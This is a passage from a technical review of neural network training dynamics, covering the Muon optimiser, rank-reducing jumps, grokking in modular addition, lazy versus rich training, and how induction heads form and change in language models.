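The order and length of the plateaus also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon is a newer optimiser that rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its components are the same size. Developers have used it for models including DeepSeek-V4, according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026).

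Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Muon that has no momentum and does the rescaling exactly rather than approximately. In the linear example, if every step uses all the data, p and q grow at the same constant speed for every component. If that speed is 1, √a grows by 1 per unit of time, and the components of strength 3, 1 and 0.1 are complete at times 1.70, 0.97 and 0.28. The weakest finishes first, whereas under gradient descent it took 17 times as long as the strongest to reach half strength. The long wait for a small gain therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the loss landscape.

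Skipping the saddles can hurt generalisation. Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven input formats and seven output formats for the same simple task, and trained it on only 14 of the 49 pairings, using either small-batch gradient descent or simplified Muon. Both methods fitted the training pairings perfectly. The network trained with gradient descent also worked on the other 35, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, the true dimension of the task. The network trained with simplified Muon failed on the other 35, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank, a measure of how many components contribute substantially.

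Training loss couldn't have distinguished these two networks. The network that moved slowly through simple solutions was the one that generalised, so a faster fall in loss is not evidence that a network has found the better latent model.

The comparison came out differently when images contained both a handwritten digit and a pixel that gave away the label. When the pixel was faint, ordinary gradient descent relied more on the digit than Muon did, and its peak performance with the pixel removed was better, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Learning the strongest feature first helps only if that is the feature people want the network to use.

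Simplified Muon used small batches in the pairing task, but Jacobs and Burkholz found that noise from small batches can bring back the sequence. The parallel learning comes from discarding the size of the gradient and keeping only its direction. For one component, that means keeping only the sign of s − a. Random noise sometimes flips this sign, and it does so less often when s − a is large. Averaged over many steps, the update is then roughly proportional to s − a, and stronger components grow faster again. With a suitable rescaling of time,

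da/dt = √a (s − a).

In the example, this equation gives half-strength times of about 1.0, 1.7 and 4.9. The order is the same as under gradient descent, but the weakest component takes only about five times as long as the strongest. The gap is even smaller in actual training time, because Jacobs and Burkholz assume noise that shrinks with the loss, which speeds up the later stages. They acknowledge that their equation lacks the pronounced delays they saw in simulations, and show that adding layers strengthens the separation.

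Their evidence from larger models is less direct. In an image transformer trained with Muon, smaller batches led to a lower effective rank. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only about 0.6 per cent. These results fit the theory but don't establish the order in which the models learned, because the measurements were made on finished models.

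### One-way jumps to lower rank

In the cases so far, training mostly adds complexity. Wang and Jacot proved that noise and weight decay together can also reduce it in linear networks with at least three layers. They studied matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. Many tables agree with the known entries, and the usual aim is to find the one with the lowest rank.

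As the three-layer calculation suggests, such a network has several minima. Gradient descent on all the data can get stuck at one that fits every known entry but has too high a rank, so it fills in the missing entries wrongly. Wang and Jacot showed that if λ and the learning rate are small enough, training on randomly chosen entries always has some chance of jumping to a lower-rank minimum but cannot jump back.

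The jump can happen when training draws its examples from only a few columns of the table for many steps in a row. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights for the other columns, and there are no examples from those columns to produce gradients that would restore them. The network can't jump back because the data produce only a tiny gradient on a component that is nearly zero, so even a lucky run of examples can't rebuild the component before weight decay shrinks it again.

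Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network on a two-by-two table with one missing entry, using weight decay λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2. At about step 2,000, the network jumped from rank two to rank one. They also copied the network at different times and trained the copies with much weaker decay and a lower learning rate. Only the copies made after the jump got the missing entry right. In another test, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

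A jump of this kind does discard part of an earlier solution. It is closer to grokking than to the growth of a linear network from small weights, because the network could already fit the data and moves to a simpler solution that also fits. But Wang and Jacot warn that the average wait for a jump can be "absurdly large". Their proof also assumes that each example is drawn independently. Training usually shuffles the dataset and uses every example once per pass, which may rule out the long runs of similar examples that a jump needs.

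The theorem implies that the network eventually reaches rank one or below and stays there, even if the data require a higher rank. Very long training therefore need not find the lowest-loss model, which is why Wang and Jacot recommend training for long enough "but not too long". Their result also conflicts with the common approximation of training noise as Gaussian, under which a network can move between any two minima and tends towards those with lower loss. In their networks, the possible jumps depend on rank, so a network can move from a minimum that fits the data to one that doesn't without ever returning.

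## Grokking: which loss falls when the network changes its method

Training error is close to zero before and after a network groks. Similarly, Wang and Jacot's networks fitted the known entries of their table before and after they jumped to a lower rank. To explain why the network changes its method, we have to look at what else training can still lower.

### The original experiment

Power and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that leaves remainder x when you multiply it by y and divide by 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so it had to learn how the numbers are related from the entries alone.

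They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights, not counting those that represent the symbols, on half of the 9,312 entries. It got nearly all of these right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000, and it needed almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

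Networks also learned a mixed rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. But networks trained on x³ + xy² + y never did well on the missing entries within the time allowed, even when given 95 per cent of the table. Longer runs might have succeeded, but training doesn't always find a rule within a given time just because its formula is short.

The division run used Adam without weight decay, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late the change can come. Most of their other runs, and the addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, used AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. Whether a run used weight decay affects which loss we can say was falling.

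### The rotation rule inside the addition network

The addition network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. For a frequency k, let ω = 2πk/113. The network represents the angle of each number a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa). The attention heads and neurons then multiply these values together to get

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb),

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).

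The last step turns these into the cosine score for each candidate answer c:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc).

This is a weighted sum of two values the network has already computed, so a single matrix can compute it for all 113 candidates.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies separates the answers clearly. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

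Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. The table that converts numbers into vectors had sizeable waves at only six frequencies, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them. The matrix that turns neuron activity into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

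Periodic patterns could still be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also tested the rule by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. When they instead kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the test loss fell by 70 per cent, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007. The rule therefore accounts for the network's success, and the rest of the computation makes its predictions slightly worse.

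### Memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up

Once they knew the final rule, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores. It measures how well the unfinished rule works by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are missing. It measures how well the network does without the rule. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so losing five should hardly affect them.

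During memorisation, which lasted about 1,400 passes, training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its training pairs without the final rule. Test loss rose. In Nanda and colleagues' informal account, the network becomes more complex as it memorises, until weight decay balances the benefit of fitting the data more closely.

The measures then separated.

| Measure | Circuit formation (passes 1,400 to 9,400) | Clean-up (passes 9,400 to 14,000) |
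|---|---|---|
| Training loss | flat | near zero, slightly lower once the rule has taken over |
| Test loss | flat | drops suddenly |
| Sum of squared weights | falls smoothly | falls sharply |
| Restricted loss | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | rises | levels off |

The rise in excluded loss means the network was starting to rely on the rule for pairs it had already memorised. This happened thousands of passes before test accuracy climbed. The rule was present for much of the plateau, but the memorised part of the network outweighed it on unseen pairs.

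An invented example shows how training loss can stay the same during such a change. Suppose that on a training pair the rule puts the right answer ahead by 4 points and the memorised part adds another 16, for a lead of 20. On an unseen pair, the memorised part favours some wrong answer by 16, so the wrong answer wins by 12. If the rule's contribution grows to 14 and the memorised part's shrinks to 6, the lead on the training pair is still 20, but the right answer now wins on the unseen pair by 8. In this simplified example, test loss would fall gradually instead of staying flat as it did in the real run.

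The steady change in excluded loss is good evidence against an earlier explanation of grokking, that training wanders at random among solutions that fit the data until it finds one that generalises. It also supports a premise of the case for replacement, that a downhill path leads from the early solution to the later one. Networks from five random starts all finished memorising at around pass 1,400 but completed the later phases at different times.

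*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers usually derive measures like these from a finished network and then apply them to earlier versions. Someone inspecting the addition network at pass 5,000 wouldn't have known the five frequencies. They could have tested all 56 possible frequencies in turn, but only if they already suspected that the network was learning rotations.

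### What the optimiser was still reducing

The optimiser never used the test pairs, so the fall in test loss can't have caused the change. The remaining possible causes are the training loss and the weights.

After the network gets every pair right, greater confidence still lowers the training loss. But in Nanda and colleagues' runs with different amounts of data, that loss dropped below 0.000001 almost immediately, leaving very little to gain. During circuit formation, it stayed flat while the sum of squared weights fell. The training loss plus any positive multiple of that sum was therefore also falling, even though the usual curves showed a plateau.

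Nanda and colleagues therefore think that weight decay drove the formation of the rule. When they trained a similar network without it, excluded loss didn't rise, which suggests that the remaining training error was too small to produce the rule in the time available. They also tried penalising the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which never led to grokking. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, therefore favours the rule, but not every penalty on large weights does. They suspect that the absolute-value penalty pushes the network to use few neurons, whereas the rotation rule needs many.

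They also report that the training loss ends slightly lower under the rule than under memorisation. A short calculation shows why this can happen even if the weights are the main cause. Suppose a method needs squared weights of P²s to put the right answer ahead by s, and the training loss is about e^(−s). The regularised loss is then

e^(−s) + (λ/2)P²s,

which is lowest when e^(−s) = (λ/2)P². A method that needs less weight therefore settles at a lower training loss too. With invented values of λ = 0.00001, P² = 4 for memorising and P² = 1 for the rule, the result is:

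| | Memorising | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.000020 | 0.000005 |
| Penalty on the weights | 0.000216 | 0.000061 |
| Regularised loss | 0.000236 | 0.000066 |

About 91 per cent of the fall in the regularised loss comes from the weight penalty, and the rest comes from the training loss. The training loss falls only because the rule needs smaller weights to reach a given level of confidence. Grokking in the addition network therefore mainly reflects a preference for smaller weights, and the better predictions on unseen pairs are a side effect.

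If that is right, the same pressure should be able to make a good network worse. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) produced this effect in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* and called it misgrokking. They trained a simple network with weight decay on 32 examples to separate two classes of points with a wide gap between them. The network soon reached 100 per cent accuracy on test points, but after much longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

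Smaller weights can't explain every case, though. Power and colleagues' division run had no weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 using plain gradient descent with no penalty, so training lowered only the training loss. The network grokked while its weights grew. Grokking can therefore result from a preference for smaller weights or from the remaining training error, depending on the network. Training doesn't respond to the error on unseen examples in either case.

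### From fixed features to learned ones

It isn't obvious why smaller weights go with better predictions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against the size of the weights and found that training loss usually looked like an L and test loss like a U. A network with large weights can fit its training data, but its weights have to shrink before it does well on new data. Lyu and colleagues object that weight size alone can't explain the improvement. In many common networks, doubling every weight multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which leaves the network's choice of answer unchanged. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and late generalisation as unclear.

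Kumar and colleagues suggest that the size of the starting weights matters because it affects how the network learns. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the network's output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The features of the input x in this formula depend only on the starting weights. Training adjusts how they are combined but doesn't change them. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features change too. Large starting weights make training lazier, and so does multiplying the network's output by a large number. If the multiplier is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output, so the features barely change.

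On this account, a network first fits its training data almost as a fixed-feature model would, and learns better features later. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a target of ½(β · x)², which depends on only one direction, β, in a D-dimensional input. A fixed-feature model needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, but a network that learns features needs only about D. For D = 100, that is 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constants. With a number of examples in between, the fixed features can fit the training data but predict poorly on new inputs, while learned features have enough data to predict well.

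In the experiment, test loss rose at first because the network was fitting the data partly with linear terms, which the target doesn't contain. It fell once the neurons' weights lined up with β. A larger output multiplier lengthened the delay before this fall, and a small enough one removed it. In the limit of a very large multiplier, the network never learned new features and its final predictions were poor. *Position* (2025) accordingly attributes grokking to a badly chosen initial scale.

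Kumar and colleagues also found that networks with starting features less suited to the task ended with lower test loss. Those features left more error, so the network had to learn better ones. This supports the view that early solutions persist, because a fairly good early solution can keep a network from learning a better one, much as an easy feature can keep it from learning other features in gradient starvation.

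Lyu and colleagues proved a version of this account for networks with weight decay. The starting weights have a large scale r, and λ is small. At first, weight decay shrinks the weights roughly in proportion to re^(−λt), but their direction hardly changes, and the network behaves like a fixed-feature model that fits the training data. This phase ends when re^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, which happens at

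t ≈ (1/λ) log r.

Soon afterwards, the network reaches a solution that satisfies the basic conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible weights. With r = 100 and λ = 0.001, the switch happens at about t = 4,600. Doubling r delays the switch by only about 700, but halving λ doubles the time before it happens.

In linear networks, the wait at a saddle depends on how much the next component can lower the loss. In grokking, the leading term in the waiting time depends on the initial scale of the weights and the strength of weight decay, not on how much better the late solution is. A long wait therefore doesn't always mean that little improvement remains.

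The theory also explains how one process can produce both grokking and misgrokking. In Lyu and colleagues' simple classifier, the early solution spreads its weight over many inputs and the late one concentrates it on a few. The late solution suited a task in which only 3 of 100,000 inputs mattered, and test accuracy jumped to 100 per cent with 256 training examples. In the misgrokking task, the true boundary depended on many inputs, so the early solution was better.

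Feature learning can't fully explain delayed generalisation. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, where the features can't change. They suggest grokking may be possible in any model whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity.

Researchers also dispute whether the account applies to transformers. Kumar and colleagues made the delay disappear in Nanda and colleagues' transformer by multiplying its output by 0.15. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, argue that such experiments change more than how lazy the training is. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by the square of the multiplier to keep step sizes comparable. This works for plain gradient descent with squared error, but AdamW already divides out the size of the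 gradient, so the adjustment changes the steps instead of equalising them. A multiplier of 0.15 makes the learning rate about 44 times as high. Because AdamW multiplies the weight-decay coefficient λ by the learning rate, weight decay also becomes about 44 times as strong.

When Singh, Misra and Orvieto kept the learning rate fixed, the effect reversed, and larger multipliers led to earlier generalisation. They also found that the effective rank of the transformer's internal features on the training data changed throughout training. In their view, the addition transformer learns features all along and never has a truly lazy phase. These findings weaken the evidence from transformers but not from Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task, which used plain gradient descent and squared error.

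### Whether the late solution is the best one

The late solution in the addition network is clearly better than the early one, but the removal test showed that a cleaner version of the same rule would predict unseen pairs even better. Nanda and colleagues' five networks learned different versions of the rule, each using three to five frequencies in different combinations, but their final test losses all lay between 0.0000002 and 0.00000025. The random start affects which of these nearly equally good solutions a network reaches.

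Theory doesn't settle the question either. For classifiers, Lyu and colleagues proved only that the late solution meets conditions that are necessary for the smallest-weight solution, but that other solutions can also meet. They proved a stronger result for filling in missing entries of a low-rank table. If enough entries are known and training continues indefinitely, the network converges to the global minimum of the regularised loss. In their experiment, they trained the network on 5 per cent of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table. It fitted those entries in about 10 steps with an early solution that filled every unknown entry with zero, and the test loss fell sharply only after about a million steps.

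Transformers can also learn different algorithms for addition. According to Singh, Misra and Orvieto's summary of *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues called the rotation rule the "clock" algorithm and found that some networks used a related method, the "pizza" algorithm, while others used further variants. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other.

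So training doesn't lead every network to the same way of adding. But the result doesn't show that any of these networks missed the algorithm with the lowest regularised loss, because that algorithm may differ between architectures. A direct test would compare the regularised loss of the two algorithms within the same architecture.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto's own experiments show that the delay before generalisation can vary even among networks that reach similar solutions. They repeated the addition experiment with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector of activations to a fixed mean and spread, at different points in the transformer. Networks that normalised only the input to the neurons generalised first, followed by those that normalised the inputs to both the attention heads and the neurons, then those that normalised only the inputs to the attention heads,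 and finally those with no normalisation. All four kinds ended with the periodic structure of a rotation-like rule. How fast a network fitted its training pairs didn't predict how soon it would generalise.

Normalising the input to the neurons seems to bring grokking forward because it stops the network from using vector length to memorise answers. When Singh, Misra and Orvieto removed information about the length of the input vectors from a network without normalisation, its training loss rose sharply during memorisation, but less so once the network grokked. Its memorised answers had therefore relied partly on vector length. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also brought grokking forward.

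Normalising only the inputs to the "queries" and "keys", which attention heads use to select the positions they read from, had the opposite effect. Attention became too concentrated on single positions, but the rotation rule has to combine information from both numbers. These networks had not generalised after 10,000 passes. Since Nanda and colleagues' original network generalised at around that point, the runs are too short to distinguish a permanent failure from a longer delay.

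## Induction heads: replacing a simple predictor or building on it

The addition network had almost no prediction error left to reduce when it changed its method. Language models always have some left, and the prediction loss itself falls when induction heads form. Induction heads are therefore a more direct test of whether training discards a simple predictor or adds to it once a better one is available.

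### How two heads copy a pattern

Suppose a model is given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next token, with each word counting as one token. The circuit's first head copies information about the preceding token into every position, so the position of "sat" holds both "sat" and the fact that "cat" came just before. At the final "cat", the second head attends to positions whose preceding token was "cat". Here that is the position of "sat", so the head raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

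The second head can't do this alone. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and reads mostly from the positions that match. Without the first head, the key at "sat" would contain only "sat", and a query for "cat" would not match it. So the circuit normally needs two layers, one to write the preceding token into the key and one to search for it.

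The rule works for any pair of tokens. To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models a random sequence of tokens and then repeated it. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and raised that token's score. Knowing which tokens usually occur together doesn't help predict a random sequence, so this test distinguishes between copying from the context and using associations stored in the weights.

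### The change in language models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. With a difference of 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

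Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump where the loss fell faster than just before or after. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

To test whether the circuit was responsible, Olsson and colleagues changed how heads compute their keys. The new key for position j was

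σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_{j−1},

where k_j is the ordinary key, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key for "sat" now contains some of the key for "cat", so one head can do a job that normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small, trained attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this test on their largest models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. They note that these models may have learned to combine layers in general when the induction heads formed, which could have produced both the heads and other sources of in-context learning.

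In the large models, the change came perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. It was late only relative to the models' first predictors, which rely on how often words and word pairs occur. Induction heads are good evidence about how models get beyond those predictors, but provide little evidence about the rest of training.

### From counting symbols to counting pairs

It is hard to tell exactly which predictor a model is using on ordinary text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed a task where the main candidates have simple formulas. Each training sequence came from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chains had two or three symbols and random transition probabilities. Remembering one chain did not help predict another, so a network had to estimate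 each chain's probabilities from that chain's sequence.

A network that ignores the sequence can only give every symbol the same probability. A better strategy is to count how often each symbol has occurred. The best is to count what has followed the current symbol, which gives

P(j follows i) = (c_ij + 1)/(N_i + k).

Here c_ij is the number of times j has followed i, N_i is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. The extra 1 and k come from initially assuming that all transition probabilities are equally likely.

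Three of the eight symbols in the sequence A B A B A A B A are B, so counting symbols gives B a probability of about 0.38 of coming next. But B has followed A three times out of four, so counting pairs gives it (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. The two strategies favour different symbols here, and you can generally tell from a network's predictions which one it is using.

Two-layer transformers went through the strategies in order. Their loss fell quickly to the level of symbol counting, improved only slightly for a long time, and then fell quickly again to near the best possible level. Their predictions were closest to symbol counts during the plateau and shifted towards pair counts at the second drop. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second attended to all the symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one. This is a form of the induction circuit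 that collects statistics instead of copying a single match.

A one-layer transformer never made the second drop. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads in each layer went through a further stage, from counts of pairs to counts of triples. Transformers with a single head per layer never got beyond counts of pairs.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data. This limits what we can conclude from their result about small datasets, but it makes the cause of the transition clearer than in grokking, because training on fresh data directly lowers the loss on unseen sequences. The networks left a workable solution for one that predicted better, which fits the first of the three views.

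### Whether the easy solution causes the delay

Symbol counting could help or hinder transformers in learning pair counting. To find out which, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on a range of distributions, from one where counting symbols was the best possible strategy to one where it was no better than giving every symbol the same probability. They tested all the transformers on the original chains. Those trained where symbol counts carried little information learned much faster and had no long plateau, even though the test chains were unlike their training chains.

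This is good evidence that the easy solution delays the better one, but the experiment also changed the task. With two symbols, both are equally common in the long run only if A is as likely to follow A as B is to follow B. Such a chain has one unknown probability instead of two, which might by itself make pair counting easier to learn. Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution may delay the better one.

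They suggest a mechanism, based on a stripped-down model with two sets of weights. The weights v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on determine how far back the first layer looks, with v₁ for the current position and v₂ for the one before. A table W determines which symbols the second layer treats as matching. The score for symbol i at position p is

Σ_t [x_t = i] Σ_s v_{t−s+1} W(x_p, x_s),

where x_t is the symbol at position t, the bracket equals 1 when x_t is i and 0 otherwise, t runs up to p, and s runs up to t. If v₁ is 1, the other v's are 0 and every entry of W is 1, the score is a count of symbol i. If instead v₂ is the only non-zero v, and W is 1 for identical symbols and 0 for different ones, the score is a count of how often i has followed the current symbol.

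Suppose the task has two symbols and all the entries start equal. The first step of gradient descent raises the entries of W for identical symbols about four times as much as the others, so the second layer moves in the right direction. But the same step raises v₁, the weight for counting symbols, the most. v₂ becomes the largest only at the second step, when W is partly correct. If W changes too slowly at first, the model drifts towards symbol counting.

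Hebbar and Hubinger asked how training could build a feature from parts that are useless separately. This model helps answer that question because its parts aren't quite useless on their own. A better W lowers the loss a little even while the first layer attends to all positions equally, and that improvement gives the first layer a useful gradient.

The explanation of the plateau is less certain. In simulations, the stripped-down model used symbol counting only briefly or not at all, although its weights could represent that strategy. The evidence that the second layer learns first was also less clear in full transformers.

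### Forming the circuit without a simpler solution

If symbol counting is an obstacle to the induction circuit, the circuit should be able to form without it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with almost no easy solution. The model sees N items, each followed by a label, then sees one item again and must produce its label. The items and labels are random vectors. The simplest useful guess is the average of all the labels, which reduces the squared error by only a fraction 1/N.

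Muşat and colleagues' simplified two-layer transformer has 28D² weights, where D is the length of each vector. They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, however large D is, if every weight starts at zero, each training step uses the entire data distribution, and the data favour no particular direction. Each of the 19 ways has its own strength, which they call a pseudo-parameter.

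Only three of the pseudo-parameters became large, and together they make up the induction circuit. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the repeated item attend to the label whose item matches, and the third copies that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so in this task, at least, it doesn't need an earlier solution to build on.

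With only the three pseudo-parameters, the time needed to form the circuit grows with the square of the prompt's length. A longer prompt has more wrong labels but still only one right one, so the signal is weaker at the start.

### What sets the timing in ordinary text

In ordinary text, longer contexts have the opposite effect on the number of training steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with many combinations of batch size B (the number of passages per update) and context size C (the number of tokens per passage). They found that induction heads begin to form after about

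e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates. The formula gives these values for three settings in the range they tested:

| Passages per update | Tokens per passage | Updates before induction heads | Tokens before induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 10,200 | 21 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

With larger batches and longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer updates but more total tokens. The number of tokens at which they form therefore means little without the batch and context size, and "late" can refer to very different amounts of data. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion weights.

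Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many of the training passages contained a repeated word pair. More repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started, but didn't significantly change when they started. No induction heads formed in 1 billion tokens of training when only 30 per cent of the passages contained repeated pairs, or when the passages were 16 tokens or shorter. Whether they formed also depended on how reliably a repeated word was followed by the same word as before. A network that can represent a better predictor may therefore never learn it if it seldom lowers the loss on the training data, although these runs were too short to rule out a much later start.

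Aoyama and colleagues report a non-monotonic relation between when induction heads form and the final validation loss. Later formation sometimes goes with a lower loss and sometimes with a higher one. Settings such as batch size can also affect the final loss in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the timing itself matters.

### Steady data behind a sudden change

A few unusually informative training passages might cause such a sudden change. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for such passages in the training data of four small Pythia language models, with 14 to 160 million weights. They used gradients to estimate how much each passage contributed to an induction head, then retrained the models with the most influential passages repeated or removed.

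Repeating these passages, which were at most 10 per cent of the data, made induction heads form sooner. Removing them delayed or weakened the heads, while removing the same number of random passages had almost no effect. Many of the influential passages were highly repetitive text, such as markup, mathematical typesetting code, and apparent garbage that repeated the same few letters. The models' in-context learning rose and fell with their induction heads, which supports the causal link that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

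But the influential passages were spread evenly over training. When Chen, Luo and Pan replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500, during the transition, with influential passages from earlier or later steps, the replacements worked about as well. Induction heads kept developing even when the model learned from only a random 5 per cent of the passages in this period. The changes to the data affected how quickly the heads formed, but the models eventually reached similar induction scores.

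Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the circuit develops by steady accumulation until it reaches a threshold. However, their measurements only show that the useful data arrived steadily. The even spread of useful passages also fits a slow escape from a saddle point, which can change a model suddenly even when the data stays the same. The even spread does count against the idea that a model keeps its first predictor until it happens to meet the right examples.

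### What happens to the earlier predictor

In the Markov-chain task, pair counting replaced symbol counting. In the simplified model, the two strategies need different values for the same weights, so the model can't fully implement both. Keeping symbol counting would also add almost nothing to a network's predictions once it has learned what tends to follow each symbol.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar replacement in a two-layer transformer that had to label an item using examples in its prompt. Early in training, the first-layer heads helped to lower the loss directly, perhaps through simple associations between pairs of tokens. By the end, induction heads in the second layer produced the answers, and the first layer was needed only for its input to the second. Cutting the direct path from the first layer to the output, while leaving that input intact,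 reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent.

In both tasks, the induction circuit can answer essentially every question, but it can't predict every word in ordinary text. When a word appears for the first time, the circuit has no earlier occurrence to copy from, so the model still needs statistics on which words usually follow it.

Measurements by Olsson and colleagues suggest that language models keep and extend this knowledge. After the transition, the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens continued to fall by about the same amount, with the difference between them staying at about 0.4 nats, so the models were still learning things that helped at both positions. This doesn't establish that the original word-pair circuits survived, because newer circuits could have replaced them. But it would be surprising if induction heads had displaced stored associations in general.

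The new circuit can still make some predictions worse. The opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it first mentions "Mrs Potter". During the transition, the models got worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they now predicted "Dursley" again. They got better at predicting the last part of "Dursleys", a name that recurs throughout the passage. Average loss still fell because repetition is common in text.

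So whether a network keeps its old predictor seems to depend on how much of the old one's function the new one can perform. If so, a network would be more likely to lose its model of human values to a new model that made it redundant than to one that only corrected for the raters' occasional mistakes. Experiments on symbols and word pairs can't show which case applies.

### The same function in different heads

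Induction heads may also change after they form. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined copies of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B saved throughout their training. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts language model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and the other two are also language models. Xu gave the models random sequences containing one repeated pair of tokens, and classified a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times a baseline level.

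The first induction heads appeared after about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo. In OLMoE, they had appeared by 20 billion tokens, the earliest published checkpoint. Xu compared the heads that passed the test at these points with those that passed at the end of training, after 300 billion to 5,100 billion tokens. Of the heads that passed at either point, 33% passed at both in Pythia and OLMo, and 29% did in OLMoE.

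In OLMo, the overlap was low only because more heads joined the circuit later. None dropped out, so these figures do not show that two-thirds of the circuit was replaced. The final circuits also had only three or four heads each, so a single head changes the ratio a lot. When the required attention level was changed from 50 times the baseline to other values between 30 and 100 times, the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.5.

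Induction heads did turn over in the other two models. The two strongest induction heads in OLMoE at formation had attention levels of 165 and 156 times the baseline, but these fell to 3 and 1 by the end. Another head rose from 25 to 165. Xu trained none of these models and had only one run of each, so different heads might well have weakened and strengthened in a second run.

To find out whether the fading heads still mattered, Xu removed them at different points in training and measured how often the model completed the repeated pair correctly. Removing Pythia's fading heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points just after they formed but did not lower it at the end of training. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains. In OLMoE, removing the fading heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points just after they formed and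 by 4.0 points at the end. The two strongest of these heads had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token rather than to the token after it.

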